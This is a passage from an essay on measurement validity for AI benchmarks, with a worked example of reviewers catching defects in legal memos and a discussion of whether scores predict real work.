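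In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a second study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's memos. Both findings can be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit a decisive case, because the first study didn't test whether the system could find cases and the second counted only invented citations. Findings from two studies can be combined only if the studies match in the system tested, the kind of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For example, a benchmark score for a bare model doesn't automatically apply to a product with a different harness.

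Even studies that match can mislead when combined. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the quality of its draft and $Z$ the quality of the memo after review. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B).$$

A study of reviewers usually estimates $P(Z \mid D)$, which leaves out $B$. The omission is harmless only if review works equally well for strong and weak systems.

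Suppose a strong system produces 10 defective memos per 100 and a weak one produces 40, and reviewers catch 90% of all these defects. If that rate applied to each system, 1 defective memo would remain from the strong system and 4 from the weak one. But the strong system's defects may be omitted cases, which reviewers catch 60% of the time, while the weak one's are invented citations, which they catch 97.5% of the time. The overall rate is still 90%, since reviewers catch 6 + 39 = 45 of the 50 defects, but 4 defective memos remain from the strong system and 1 from the weak one.

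Reynolds acknowledges that existing theories of validity can already accommodate this problem, and offers a procedure for finding such gaps. The argument applies directly to general intelligence, because success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles is equally consistent with general capability and with skill at short tasks in familiar formats that resemble the system's training data. Adding a fifth subject in the same format doesn't help decide between these explanations. Testers would have to change the format, length or familiarity of the tasks and see whether the system still does well.

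### Prediction without a settled construct

Many people who use test scores don't need a theory of intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl note that a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. One could treat AI scores the same way and ask only whether they predict well enough to support a decision.

If an index explains 77% of the variance in work scores, and both are normally distributed, the model with the higher index score also has the higher work score in about 84% of randomly chosen pairs. That is good enough for drawing up a shortlist. The index is much less useful for choosing among the leading models, because their scores are close together. A buyer does better to test those models on a sample of the actual work, as Reynolds also recommends. For example, a law firm can measure defects in its own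 reviewed memos without deciding whether the system has a general ability to reason about law.

But a prediction can be trusted only as far as there is evidence that the link between scores and work still holds. That link weakens if developers start training for the index, and it may change when a new kind of model arrives. Zhou and colleagues' predictor also became less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl noted a similar limit for counsellors, who often have to forecast how someone will behave in a situation for which nobody has measured the test's accuracy. They then have to rely on what psychologists know about the construct. Most claims about general intelligence are of this kind, because they concern tasks that nobody has yet given the system.
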